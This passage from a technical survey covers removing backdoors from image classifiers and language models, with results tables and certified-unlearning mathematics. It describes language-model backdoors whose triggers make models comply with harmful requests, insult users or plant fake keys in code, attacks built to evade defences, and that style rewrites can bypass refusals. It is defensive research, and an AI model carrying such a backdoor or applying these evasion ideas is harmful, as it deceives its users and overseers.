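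Their solution is to keep a copy of the poisoned model for comparison. Suppose a triggered frog still fools the model under repair. Both models then call it an aeroplane, so the picture is what Wei and colleagues call a shared adversarial example, one that leads both models to the same wrong answer. The method has two alternating steps:

1. For each clean image, find a small change that fools both models and makes their predictions agree.
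2. Train the repaired model to classify clean images correctly and to avoid the poisoned model's wrong answer ỹ on the changed images. The penalty for the second part is −log(1 − p), where p is the repaired model's probability for ỹ.

On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, a blended trigger still worked 38% of the time after ordinary adversarial training, and clean accuracy was 46.4%. After shared adversarial unlearning, the trigger almost never worked, and clean accuracy was 51.5%. Its search takes five gradient steps per image before each update, so each pass takes several times as much compute as a pass of ordinary fine-tuning.

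The repair still depends on a limit on how much each pixel value can change, which Wei and colleagues set at 0.2. They tested it against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the picture. On CIFAR-10, WaNet's largest pixel change averaged 0.17, within the limit, and the repair worked. On Tiny ImageNet the average was 0.35, and the repair failed.

### The five methods on the same attacks

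Wei and colleagues ran all five methods on CIFAR-10 models with 10% of the training data poisoned, and gave each method a set of clean images 5% the size of the training set. The table lists the success rates of five of their seven attacks. The averages in the last row are calculated from their figures for these five.

| Trigger | No repair | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning | I-BAU | Shared adversarial unlearning |
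|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White corner square | 95.0% | 1.3% | 57.1% | 4.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Picture blended over the whole image | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 84.9% | 14.0% | 6.1% |
| Different for each image | 98.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 63.4% | 1.3% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 99.3% | 1.4% | 99.0% | 40.0% | 21.8% | 4.2% |
| Clean-label wave pattern | 98.3% | 98.3% | 26.2% | 36.4% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
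| Average clean accuracy | 90.6% | 90.2% | 91.6% | 90.2% | 88.6% | 90.1% |

Neural Cleanse changed neither the attack success rate nor the clean accuracy for the blended and clean-label attacks, so its outlier test presumably found nothing. Both triggers cover the whole image, which breaks the method's assumption that the trigger is small. The correct labels in the clean-label attack probably don't explain the failure, since this defender never sees the training labels.

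Image-specific triggers break I-BAU's assumption of one shared pattern, and the attack still succeeded 63.4% of the time. Neural Cleanse makes a similar assumption but stopped the same attack, perhaps because some fixed pattern also set off the backdoor, which won't always happen. *INK* (2023) presents another attack with image-specific triggers. That attack left the model with roughly the same anomaly index as a clean one and also survived fine-pruning.

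Adversarial neuron pruning did far worse on the blended trigger than in Wu and Wang's tests, where it left the attack with a 0.5% success rate using a fifth as many clean images. On Tiny ImageNet it also lost about 15 points of clean accuracy on average. I-BAU did even worse there, leaving the simple white-square attack with a 98.3% success rate. Good results on one dataset and network are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

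Blocking the attack did not always restore the correct label. After shared adversarial unlearning, the clean-label trigger worked only 1.7% of the time, but the model labelled only 58% of the triggered images correctly. This is because the second part of its training only steers it away from the poisoned model's answer.

### Where these methods stand in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use these methods mainly to test new attacks. Arazzi and colleagues tested their attack, which works through deletion requests, against three representative defences, including Neural Cleanse and I-BAU. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) applies Neural Cleanse, with an extra penalty that favours smooth masks, to a backdoor that is planted in pretrained image encoders and becomes active after fine-tuning.

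Attackers can design around a defence's known assumptions. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) describes a backdoor that its creator can later remove through unlearning, and finds that fine-pruning cannot lower the backdoor's success rate without also reducing accuracy on clean data.

*DF-LoGiT* (2026) targets trigger reconstruction with a vision transformer backdoor that activates only when several trigger parts appear together, such as two out of three. The usual search for a trigger then finds many large patterns that can make the model predict almost any class, so the real target class no longer stands out. Restricting the search to small areas did not help, because the recovered triggers did not activate the backdoor.

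*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) treats the approach behind I-BAU as a case of a network losing old knowledge during new training. In BPO, another method from 2026, the defender plants a new backdoor to overwrite the attacker's, then unlearns the new one.

*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) adapted BPO to a model that retrieves text for a search agent. The adapted version removed the defender's own backdoor, but unlearning for longer did not consistently improve results against the attacker's backdoor. Simpler repairs also failed. After pruning or fine-tuning with 27,500 clean examples, the system still scored about 29 to 30 points lower on triggered questions than on clean ones in one of the two question sets.

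## Removing backdoors from language models

Most repairs for image classifiers use gradients to search for the trigger. Pixel values vary smoothly, so Neural Cleanse and I-BAU can start from any pattern and improve it in small steps. A text trigger consists of discrete tokens, which cannot be adjusted in small steps. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁴ possible triggers of 12 tokens, and each could appear anywhere in the prompt. Some backdoors respond to any request in Shakespearean English, or to a particular sentence structure, rather than to a fixed string.

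The range of possible outputs also makes backdoors in language models harder to find. A classifier has a fixed list of classes, so Neural Cleanse can test them one by one, but an attacker might want a language model to insult its users, write insecure code or switch to French. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) calls the range of possible targets essentially unbounded. DUP avoided this difficulty because its models only had to choose between a few labels.

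In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that ordinary safety training could leave a language model's backdoor in place. Several later methods look for the backdoor in the model's activations, where every kind of trigger works by changing a vector.

### When the trigger is known

An owner who knows the trigger can insert it into ordinary prompts and fine-tune the model to give normal answers. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) object in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* that fine-tuning also changes how the model responds to everything else. Their method, NEEDLE, edits the weights directly, without training.

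A language model represents each token as a vector, and each layer adds to that vector. Earlier research found that some behaviours correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. For example, removing one direction makes a model much less likely to refuse harmful requests. NEEDLE looks for a direction that corresponds to the backdoor.

1. Run 100 prompts with and without the trigger, and average the activations over each set of responses. Subtract the ordinary average from the triggered one, remove any part of the result that lies along the ordinary average, and scale it to length 1. This gives the backdoor direction b.
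2. Compare 100 responses in which the model refuses a harmful request with 100 in which it complies. The average difference gives one refusal direction, and the three main ways in which individual pairs depart from that average give three more. These four perpendicular directions are the columns of a matrix R.
3. Change each layer's output matrices so that they can no longer write anything along b.
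4. Correct for side effects. Editing one layer changes what the next one receives, so the method works upwards from layer 12 to layer 34. After each edit it fits a small adjustment that restores the refusal components to their earlier values.

The simplest edit in step 3 would replace an output matrix W with W − b(bᵀW). But b usually overlaps with the refusal directions, so this edit would weaken refusal as well. NEEDLE first takes the part of b that is perpendicular to them:

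u = b − RRᵀb

It then makes the edit along u:

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

As a result, the layer's output has no component along the backdoor direction (bᵀW′ = 0), and its components along the refusal directions are unchanged (RᵀW′ = RᵀW).

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, the refusal direction is (1, 0), the backdoor direction b is (0.6, 0.8), and a layer is about to add the vector (2, 1). The component of that vector along b is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The simple edit subtracts 2b and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which removes the backdoor component but also reduces the refusal component from 2 to 0.8.

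With NEEDLE, u is (0, 0.8) and ‖u‖² is 0.64, so the result is (2, 1) − 2 × (0, 0.8)/0.64 = (2, −1.5). Its component along b is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, and its refusal component is still 2. The edit moves the vector by 2.5 instead of 2, and this distance grows as the two directions get closer. If they coincide, u is zero and the formula divides by zero.

Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on Gemma-3 and Qwen3 models with about 4 billion parameters each. They implanted backdoors with three effects: replying "You are stupid!", refusing harmless requests, and inserting a fake secret key into code. For each effect, they made one version triggered by the word "BadMagic" and another triggered by a sentence about the current year.

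The table gives averages over the six backdoors. CROW fine-tunes the model while discouraging abrupt changes in activations between layers. BD-VAX trains clean and backdoored variants of the model, uses the differences in their weights to decide which parts of the model to suppress, and then fine-tunes it. Benchmark changes are relative to the backdoored model, and changes in harmful answers are in percentage points.

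| Repair | Attack success, Gemma / Qwen | Benchmark scores, Gemma / Qwen | Harmful answers, Gemma / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% / 99.1% | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% / 5.0% | −0.5% / −0.7% | +4.0 / −3.7 |
| Fine-tuning on clean prompts | 69.3% / 65.4% | +0.8% / +2.0% | +1.4 / −2.4 |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger inserted | 29.4% / 29.6% | +0.7% / +1.9% | +6.0 / +3.4 |
| CROW | 5.0% / 63.3% | −14.8% / −4.5% | +19.8 / +3.6 |
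| BD-VAX | 37.6% / 27.8% | +1.6% / +3.9% | +6.5 / +1.4 |

NEEDLE also changed the models' responses to ordinary prompts the least. The KL divergence from the backdoored model was 0.03 for Gemma and 0.11 for Qwen, compared with about 0.5 for either kind of fine-tuning.

The averages make the comparison between NEEDLE and the other method that requires knowing the trigger look clearer than it is. That method, fine-tuning with the trigger inserted, cut the success rates of the insult and refusal backdoors to 1% or less on both models. It failed only on the code backdoor, which still worked 84% to 92% of the time. That backdoor activates only when the trigger appears in a coding request, and the fine-tuning used 100 general instructions, while NEEDLE used coding prompts to estimate the direction. The same fine-tuning on coding prompts might have worked as well, but Kim and colleagues do not report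 that test.

NEEDLE did worst on the refusal backdoor, where the attacker's target output is itself a refusal. On Qwen, this backdoor still succeeded 11.5% or 15.5% of the time, depending on the trigger. The cosine similarity between the backdoor direction and the refusal subspace averaged 0.86, compared with 0.6 in the example above, so it is hard to remove the backdoor direction and keep the refusal subspace.

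Protecting refusal limits the rise in harmful answers that the repair can cause. On Gemma's "BadMagic" insult backdoor, the simple edit raised the rate of harmful answers by 14.0 percentage points. Protecting a single refusal direction reduced the increase to 11.6 points, and the full method reduced it to 5.8. The apparent safety improvement on Qwen comes mostly from one of the six backdoored models, which gave harmful answers to 57% of harmful prompts before the repair and 28% afterwards. In the other five, the rate of harmful answers rose by 1.2 points on average.

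The method also cut the success rate of an insult backdoor from 100% to 0.5% in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. But the model's owner must know the trigger and how the attacker inserts it, so a separate tool may first have to find the trigger. None of the attackers in these tests tried to evade the method, for instance by spreading the backdoor over several directions.

### Searching for the trigger's effect

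An earlier method, *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), looks for a similar shift in the activations without knowing the trigger. Plots of ninth-layer activations from several backdoored models showed that, in each model, adding the trigger shifted the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. A defender can therefore search for a vector δ that has the same effect as the trigger, and can adjust it in small steps, which isn't possible with a string of tokens.

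BEEAR alternates between two searches, much as I-BAU does with pixels. Let F_θ(x, δ) be the output of a model with weights θ on prompt x when the defender adds δ to its activations, and let L be the loss for a given answer. The first search looks for one shift that makes the model start to comply with harmful prompts instead of refusing them:

min over δ of the average of [L(F_θ(x, δ), "Sure") − L(F_θ(x, δ), refusal)]

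The second changes the weights so that the model refuses despite that shift and still answers ordinary prompts normally:

min over θ of the average of L(F_θ(x, δ), refusal) + the average of L(F_θ(x′, 0), normal answer)

Here x′ stands for the ordinary prompts. Zeng and colleagues used 400 harmful prompts and 300 ordinary ones, and added δ to the last five tokens of each harmful prompt. They stopped when the model's score on a helpfulness test levelled off. A defender can measure this score without the trigger.

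BEEAR was tested on eight backdoored models. In seven, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, and BEEAR reduced the attack's success rate from 76–95% to at most 7.5%. The eighth model wrote insecure code in 8 of 17 tasks before BEEAR was applied and in none afterwards.

The BEEAR paper compares its method with a direct search for trigger tokens. When the defender guessed the trigger's length and position correctly, the direct search reduced one attack's success rate to 3.3%, but it took 22.7 hours. When the position was wrong, the attack still succeeded 72% of the time. BEEAR reduced the success rate to 4.2% and 7.5% in the same two cases, and took about six minutes each time.

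To use BEEAR, a defender needs a rough idea of what the attacker wants. Searching for a shift towards "Sure" makes sense if the backdoor turns off refusals, but may miss a backdoor that inserts a particular web address.

BEEAR's results were weaker in later tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, Iwahana and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate of a random-string trigger from 84% to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. A trigger based on Shakespearean style still worked 59% of the time.

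### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Two papers from June 2026 explore a less direct approach. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, hoping that this will also weaken the attacker's backdoor.

Iwahana and colleagues mainly studied backdoors that turn off refusals. For a model that has already finished training, their procedure has two stages:

1. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", each with a harmful answer. Include other harmful requests without the word, each with a refusal. This plants what they call a dummy backdoor.
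2. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", now with refusals as the answers.

An owner who is still training the model can add the dummy examples to the training data and carry out the second stage afterwards.

The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B still answered harmful requests with each of three kinds of unknown trigger: a random string, Shakespearean style and an unusual sentence structure.

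| Repair | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

On Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, no attack succeeded more than about 3% of the time after the dummy-backdoor repair. Helpfulness scores stayed about the same for Llama and Qwen but fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 for Mistral. Each success rate comes from a single run on 99 prompts, so one prompt changes the rate by about one percentage point.

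The method worked in several harder cases when the defender planted the dummy during training. It removed three unknown backdoors at once, leaving attack success rates of about 4% or less, and it worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In another test, the trigger made Llama give wrong answers to mathematics problems. The repair raised accuracy on triggered problems from 2% to 70.5%, close to the 72% on problems without a trigger.

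However, the dummy backdoor has to match the attacker's aim. When the researchers planted and removed a dummy backdoor for insults, an attacker's backdoor that turned off refusals mostly survived. Its success rate fell from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, and did not fall on Mistral.

The experiments also do not show that planting the dummy is necessary. The "fine-tuning on refusals" comparison used plain harmful requests, and Iwahana and colleagues do not report what happens if the defender skips the first stage and only trains the model to refuse requests that contain an odd word.

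### How far removal transfers

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied transfer between backdoors with different effects. They tried to give eight backdoors to each of six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The backdoors switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lower case, or produced the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". A few attempts failed, mostly with the letter-case backdoors in the smaller models.

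To remove a backdoor, researchers in one study trained the model for 20 more steps on ordinary web text. They inserted the backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples and left the text after it unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. At 1,024 samples per step, the trigger appeared in only about 205 samples.

On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost intact. Training on the same kind of text without any trigger had no effect on the backdoors, so further training alone does not explain the suppression. The two fixed-sentence backdoors generally survived the removal of any other kind of backdoor.

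Bouger and colleagues varied the trigger exposure rate, the share of samples that contain the known trigger, while removing the French and positive-text backdoors from Llama-3.1-8B. As the rate rose, the other backdoors weakened rapidly, and then the effect levelled off. A higher learning rate also weakened them further. A defender controls both settings but, without knowing the attacker's trigger, cannot measure whether they are high enough.

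### Do the backdoors share a mechanism?

Both papers attribute transfer to similarities inside the model. Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger changed the activations and compared the directions of these changes. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind and often 0.6 to 0.8 for two of different kinds.

Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal shifted the activations in every part of the network. The French backdoor, for example, weakened more when the pattern of shifts was closer to the one produced by removing that backdoor directly. The rank correlation between the distance separating the two patterns and the remaining attack success was 0.88 to 0.95 on the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 on the Gaperon models.

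This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. If a removal turns off the French backdoor, the activations on prompts with the French trigger will move from their "on" state towards their "off" state, as they do when the defender removes that backdoor directly. So the two patterns could match simply because the removal worked, regardless of how it worked. The measure also records only how far each part of the network moved, not in which direction.

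A simpler explanation is that the experimenters planted all the backdoors in similar ways. In their main experiments, Bouger and colleagues used three rare words for every trigger, and they acknowledge that the model may have learned to ignore that template. To test this, they replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. A single pair of backdoors is too little evidence to settle the question.

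Iwahana and colleagues found a similar sign. Before they planted the dummy, the Llama and Qwen models with the random-string backdoor already answered about a third of harmful requests that included "BadMagic". Those models had apparently learned to respond to odd strings in general, so removing their response to one should weaken their response to another.

A shared template cannot explain all of these results, because a backdoor's behaviour seems to matter as much as its trigger. The fixed-sentence backdoors resisted transfer even though they had the same kind of trigger as the others. Transfer also largely failed between the insult dummy and the refusal backdoor, which both used odd strings as triggers. Yet it succeeded between "BadMagic" and a writing style, which look nothing alike.

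The success rates for style triggers may reflect an ordinary weakness in the models as well as the backdoor. Models whose only backdoor responded to a random string or sentence structure still answered 72% to 86% of harmful prompts written in Bible style, so rewriting a request may be enough to get past a model's refusals.

Similar outputs could also produce similar activations. To test this, Iwahana and colleagues compared the two string triggers with an adversarial suffix, which is text that makes a model comply without any backdoor training. On 16 prompts where all three produced nearly the same answer, the two backdoors still resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix. This makes similar outputs a less likely explanation. However, the two backdoors were trained into the same model in the same run, so the test cannot show whether they resemble each other because backdoors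 share a mechanism or because these two were trained together.

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain an earlier version of the method differently. They plant two backdoors, use an extra loss to make the backdoors' activations more similar, and then train the model to give normal answers to both triggers. They argue that the new backdoors overwrite the old one, so the attacker's trigger starts to produce the defender's reply. In one Qwen model, the layer most important to the attacker's backdoor moved from 18 to 4 after they planted their own backdoors. This suggests that planting backdoors can create an overlap with the attacker's. Overwriting cannot explain Bouger and colleagues' results, because their backdoors kept separate effects until the removal began.

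The best evidence that these results are not purely an artefact comes from tests on backdoors that other people planted. Lin and colleagues tested their method on two models that Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr had backdoored by poisoning human feedback, and report attack success rates below 10% on these and in their other main tests. Gaperon's developers planted its French and German backdoors during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues later added a lower-case backdoor to the 8-billion-parameter version, and removing it weakened both older backdoors.

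Transfer therefore occurs in some cases where the defender did not plant the original backdoor, but neither June paper demonstrates how it works. A stronger test would use backdoors from independent teams with different training methods, trigger forms and aims. It would also include attackers who try to make their backdoor's activations unlike those of any backdoor a defender is likely to plant, a possibility both papers mention but neither tests.

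### What each method needs

All these methods require access to the model's weights, but not to the poisoned data.

| Method | What the defender must know | Data | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | The trigger, how to insert it and what it does | 100 prompts with and without the trigger; 100 pairs of refused and compliant responses | No training; one pass through the layers with a direct calculation at each |
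| BEEAR | Roughly what the unwanted behaviour looks like | 400 harmful and 300 ordinary prompts | About six minutes on data-centre processors |
| Dummy backdoor | The attacker's aim | 200 triggered requests with harmful answers, 200 plain requests with refusals, 200 triggered requests with refusals | Seven to nine minutes on one workstation processor |
| Bouger and colleagues' removal | One trigger, which may be the defender's own | About 84 million tokens of web text to remove it; about 210 million to plant it | 20 training steps to remove it; 50 to plant it |
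| Lin and colleagues' method | Nothing about the attacker's trigger or target | Clean examples of the task, and copies with two planted triggers | Two rounds of fine-tuning |

*Plato's Form* (2026) describes ProtoPurify, which does most of its work in advance by comparing pairs of clean and backdoored models to build a library of typical backdoor changes. It then looks for similar changes in a new model and suppresses them. The paper reports a better balance between removing backdoors and keeping the model useful than six other methods, including against backdoors that adapt to the defence. It also reports little harm to models that have no backdoor, which matters to an owner who only suspects an attack.

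An owner who uses the dummy method to remove a backdoor that turns off refusals has to collect harmful answers and deliberately train the model to give them. The method is harder to use when the owner does not know the attacker's aim. For that case, Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting and removing several dummies with different aims, but warn that this would take more computation and could make the model less useful.

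## Unlearning with a mathematical guarantee

An owner who repairs a model with gradient ascent, Potion or REM can test whether it still reacts to a known trigger, but has no proof that the influence of the deleted examples is gone. Certified unlearning gives a proven limit on how far the distribution of unlearned models can differ from that of models retrained without the forget set.

### What epsilon and delta mean

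Let U be an unlearned model and R a model trained without the forget set. Both are random, because training shuffles the data and certified methods add noise. A method has an (ε, δ) certificate if, for every set T of possible models,

P(U in T) ≤ e^ε P(R in T) + δ

P(R in T) ≤ e^ε P(U in T) + δ

The first parameter, ε, limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and the second, δ, is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact. The definition comes from differential privacy, which limits what a computation can reveal about any one person's data.

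Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, explain certificates in terms of an observer who sees a model's weights and must decide whether its owner retrained it or used the unlearning method. Suppose the observer's test mislabels 5% of retrained models as unlearned. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, it can correctly identify at most 2.718 × 5% + 0.001%, or about 13.6%, of the unlearned models. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 5.5%. More computing power doesn't help the observer, because the limit applies to every possible test. With ε = 5, however, the limit exceeds 100%, so a test could identify every unlearned model, and a certificate with such a large ε guarantees little.

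### Removing data with one Newton step

In 2019, Chuan Guo and colleagues developed a certified method for linear classifiers that finds the new best weights with one step of Newton's method.

1. Let L(θ) be the total loss on the retain set and θ₀ the trained weights. Training minimised the loss on all the data, so the slope of the retain loss at θ₀ is usually not zero. Call this slope g.
2. Calculate H, the Hessian of the retain loss at θ₀. Close to θ₀, the slope at other weights θ is about g + H(θ − θ₀).
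3. Find the weights at which this predicted slope is zero:

   θ₁ = θ₀ − H⁻¹g

This is nearly the influence function from the search for poisoned examples, used here to change the model instead of ranking its data.

Take the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and suppose the model is a single number θ with the loss ½(θ − x)² on each example x. The best θ is the mean, 4. To delete the 10, the owner adds up the slopes for the other three numbers at θ = 4, which gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Each contributes a curvature of 1, so H is 3. The step gives 4 − 6/3 = 2, which is exactly the mean of 1, 2 and 3. (Using the Hessian of all four numbers, as some descriptions of the method do, would give 4 − 6/4 = 2.5.)

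The step is exact because the slope of a squared loss is a straight line. Most other losses have a curvature that changes with θ, so one step only approximates retraining. For example, a common loss for a count x is e^θ − xθ, where e^θ is the model's estimate. Training on the same four numbers gives an estimate of 4. At that point the retain loss has a slope of 3 × 4 − 6 = 6 and a curvature of 12, so the step lowers θ by 0.5. The estimate becomes 4e^(−0.5), or about 2.43, whereas retraining would give 2. A second step brings it to 2.04.

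To certify the result, the owner needs a limit on this remaining error. Let Δ be the step θ₁ − θ₀, X the matrix whose rows are the retained examples, and γ the fastest rate at which the second derivative of the loss can change. If no example is longer than 1, the slope left over at θ₁ has a length of at most

γ ‖X‖ ‖Δ‖ ‖XΔ‖

where ‖X‖ is the most that X can stretch a vector. For squared loss γ is zero, so there is no error. For other losses the limit grows with the square of the step.

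The owner hides the remaining error with noise added in advance. During the original training, the loss includes an extra term bᵀθ, where b is a random vector whose entries have standard deviation σ. If the slope left over after the deletion is r, then θ₁ is the exact minimum of the same problem with b − r in place of b. An observer who doesn't know b cannot easily tell this from an ordinary draw of the noise, provided r is small compared with σ. The certificate holds as long as the error limit stays below

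σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

which is about 0.2σ for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The limits from successive deletions add up. When their total passes this threshold, the owner retrains from scratch with fresh noise and the count starts again from zero.

*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) reports that Guo's group found the update about a thousand times faster than retraining. In favourable settings, the method handled up to 10,000 deletions before the model had to be retrained, with a small drop in accuracy.

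### How many steps a linear model needs

The early proofs assumed far more training examples than weights. Pandey and colleagues prove that one noisy Newton step is still enough when the two numbers are comparable. Their proof uses a slightly different definition of the certificate, based on normally distributed noise. Earlier work using the older definition had concluded that at least two steps were necessary. The proof allows several deletions at once, but their number must grow more slowly than the fourth root of the dataset's size, which is about 15 for 50,000 examples. Although the theorem concerns the limit of very large datasets, this suggests that removing 500 poisoned images is well outside its range.

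Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, ask how many steps a certified removal takes when the original and retrained models may be far apart. Their theory covers linear models with losses such as the logistic loss. With the usual penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖² on large weights, and leaving out constant factors, the number of Newton steps is at most

M√(sq/μ) + ln(sq/(μa))

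Here s is the share of the data to delete, q measures how badly the original model predicts that data, a is the error allowed before adding noise, and M measures how far the loss is from a quadratic. For gradient descent, a similar logarithm is multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the data and can be very large. Newton's method therefore has the advantage when certification requires high accuracy, although each of its steps takes more computation.

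Their results also suggest why poison is difficult to remove. They bound the distance between the original and retrained weights, and the bound grows with the *retrained* model's error on the deleted data. A model that was never trained on the white corner pixels would not classify a triggered frog as an aeroplane, so its error on that example is large. The bound is much tighter for correctly labelled frogs, which the retrained model still classifies correctly. This fits Pawelczyk and colleagues' finding that removing poison moved the weights further than removing the same number of clean examples.

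### What breaks in neural networks

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so its curvature can be negative in some directions. If the slope is 0.2 and the curvature is −0.1, the Newton step is −0.2/(−0.1) = +2, which moves the weight toward higher loss. Training can also end at many different sets of weights, so a retrained network's weights may be far from the old ones even when the data has hardly changed. A calculation around the old weights cannot bound that distance.

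The noise is another obstacle. If the owner can prove that the unlearned weights lie within a distance D of the retrained ones, adding normal noise with standard deviation

D√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

to every weight is enough to hide the difference. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 this is about 4.8D. Spread over the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, the noise forms a vector about 16,000 times as long as the gap it has to hide. The owner therefore needs a very tight bound on D, or the noise will ruin the model.

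**Damped Newton steps.** Binchi Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 to add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction:

θ₁ = θ₀ − (H + λI)⁻¹g

With λ = 0.5, the step in the example above becomes −0.2/0.4 = −0.5, which goes downhill. But damping also shortens useful steps. In a direction with a curvature of 0.5, the same λ halves the step. The proof requires a smooth loss and a known lower limit on the curvature at a unique best model. The owner of a deep network normally can't establish either condition.

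**Clipped and noisy fine-tuning.** *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does not rely on assumptions about the loss. It resembles the noisy training that did best in Pawelczyk and colleagues' Gaussian test, and it limits the weights and gradients so that the guarantee can be proved.

1. If the vector of trained weights is longer than C₀, shrink it to that length.
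2. Repeat the update θ ← θ − η(clip(g) + λθ) + ξ for T steps. Here g is the gradient on a batch of retained data, clip(g) shortens it to a length of at most C₁, λθ pulls the weights towards zero, and ξ is random noise.
3. Carry on with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set. This cannot weaken the certificate, because it does not use the forget set.

The proof compares this run with one that starts from a model trained without the forget set. After step 1, the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. Each update can then push the runs apart by at most another 2ηC₁, because both use clipped gradients from the same data. With λ = 0, the noise in each update needs a variance of

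9 ln(1/δ) (C₀ + ηC₁T)² / (ε²T)

At first, adding steps reduces the noise needed per step, because the noise from all the steps together hides the original difference. Beyond T = C₀/(ηC₁) steps, the noise needed per step rises again, because the clipped gradients can move the runs further apart over more steps.

Koloskova and colleagues deleted a random tenth of CIFAR-10 from a network with about 20,000 weights, using ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Their method took 10 epochs to reach 40% accuracy and 23 to reach 50%, while retraining took 18 and 30. The advantage shrank as the target rose, and they acknowledge that retraining may be better for an owner with enough computing power. They also tried a ResNet-18 whose feature layers had been trained on public data and stayed frozen, so only a small three-layer head needed unlearning. On CIFAR-100, unlearning took 32 epochs to reach 60% accuracy, and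 retraining took 34.

It is not clear how much of the original model survives the noisy steps. In the run the paper plots, η is 0.01 and λ is 50, so each update halves the existing weights before adding anything new. After 30 updates, the original weights have shrunk to less than a billionth of their size. Accuracy fell to almost zero, then overtook that of retraining after about one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning. Koloskova and colleagues credit the recovery to information kept from the original model, but the 30 updates may instead have produced a good starting point.

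*Descend or Rewind?* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) studies rewinding, which requires the model's owner to have saved a copy partway through training. To unlearn, the owner goes back to that copy, trains on the retain set for the K steps that remained, and adds noise once at the end. Training runs with and without the forget set drift apart a little at every step, so an earlier copy is closer to the run that never used the forget set. Rewinding always takes fewer steps than retraining, but the owner has to decide in advance which copies to keep.

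For a network, the guarantee is expensive. If training takes T steps with step size η, and Λ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, the bound on the expected distance from the retrained model is proportional to

(1 + ηΛ)^T − (1 + ηΛ)^K

If ηΛ is 0.01 and T is 1,000, rewinding halfway lowers the bound by less than 1%, and repeating 900 of the 1,000 steps lowers it by only 37%. The noise formula also has to divide by δ because the bound is on the expected distance rather than the largest possible one. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, each weight needs noise with a standard deviation about 480,000 times the bound. The method works much better for linear models. If the loss has a single, well-defined minimum, the number of steps to repeat levels off as the original training gets longer.

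Mu and Klabjan did not add the noise in their main comparison. In a small network trained on hospital records, rewinding brought the weights closer to those of a retrained model, while continuing training from the final weights moved them away. In a ResNet-18 trained to classify faces by gender, rewinding lowered accuracy on the deleted images without lowering it on others, but the distance to the retrained model hardly changed. The theorem also assumes a smooth loss, so it does not cover an ordinary ResNet-18, which uses ReLU activations.

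They object that noisy fine-tuning has a weaker certificate. It guarantees only that the unlearned model is close to a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy fine-tuning, rather than to the retrained model itself. This matters less for someone removing poison, because neither comparison model was trained on the forget set. But it does mean the certificate gives no information about how much accuracy the model loses from the noise.

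| Method | Main assumptions | Computation | Accuracy | Largest model in these tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Newton step | Linear model, convex loss | About 1,000 times faster than retraining | Small drop | Linear classifier |
| Damped Newton step | Smooth loss, known limits on curvature | One step, using an estimated Hessian | F1 score of 69.2 on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.4 for retraining | Three-layer image network |
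| Noisy fine-tuning | None about the loss | 23 epochs to reach 50% on CIFAR-10, compared with 30 for retraining | Same target for both | 20,000 weights, or a small head on a frozen ResNet-18 |
| Rewinding | Smooth loss, limits on the gradient | K of the original T steps | Held steady on test data without noise | ResNet-18, about 11 million weights |

### Deletions that are not a random sample

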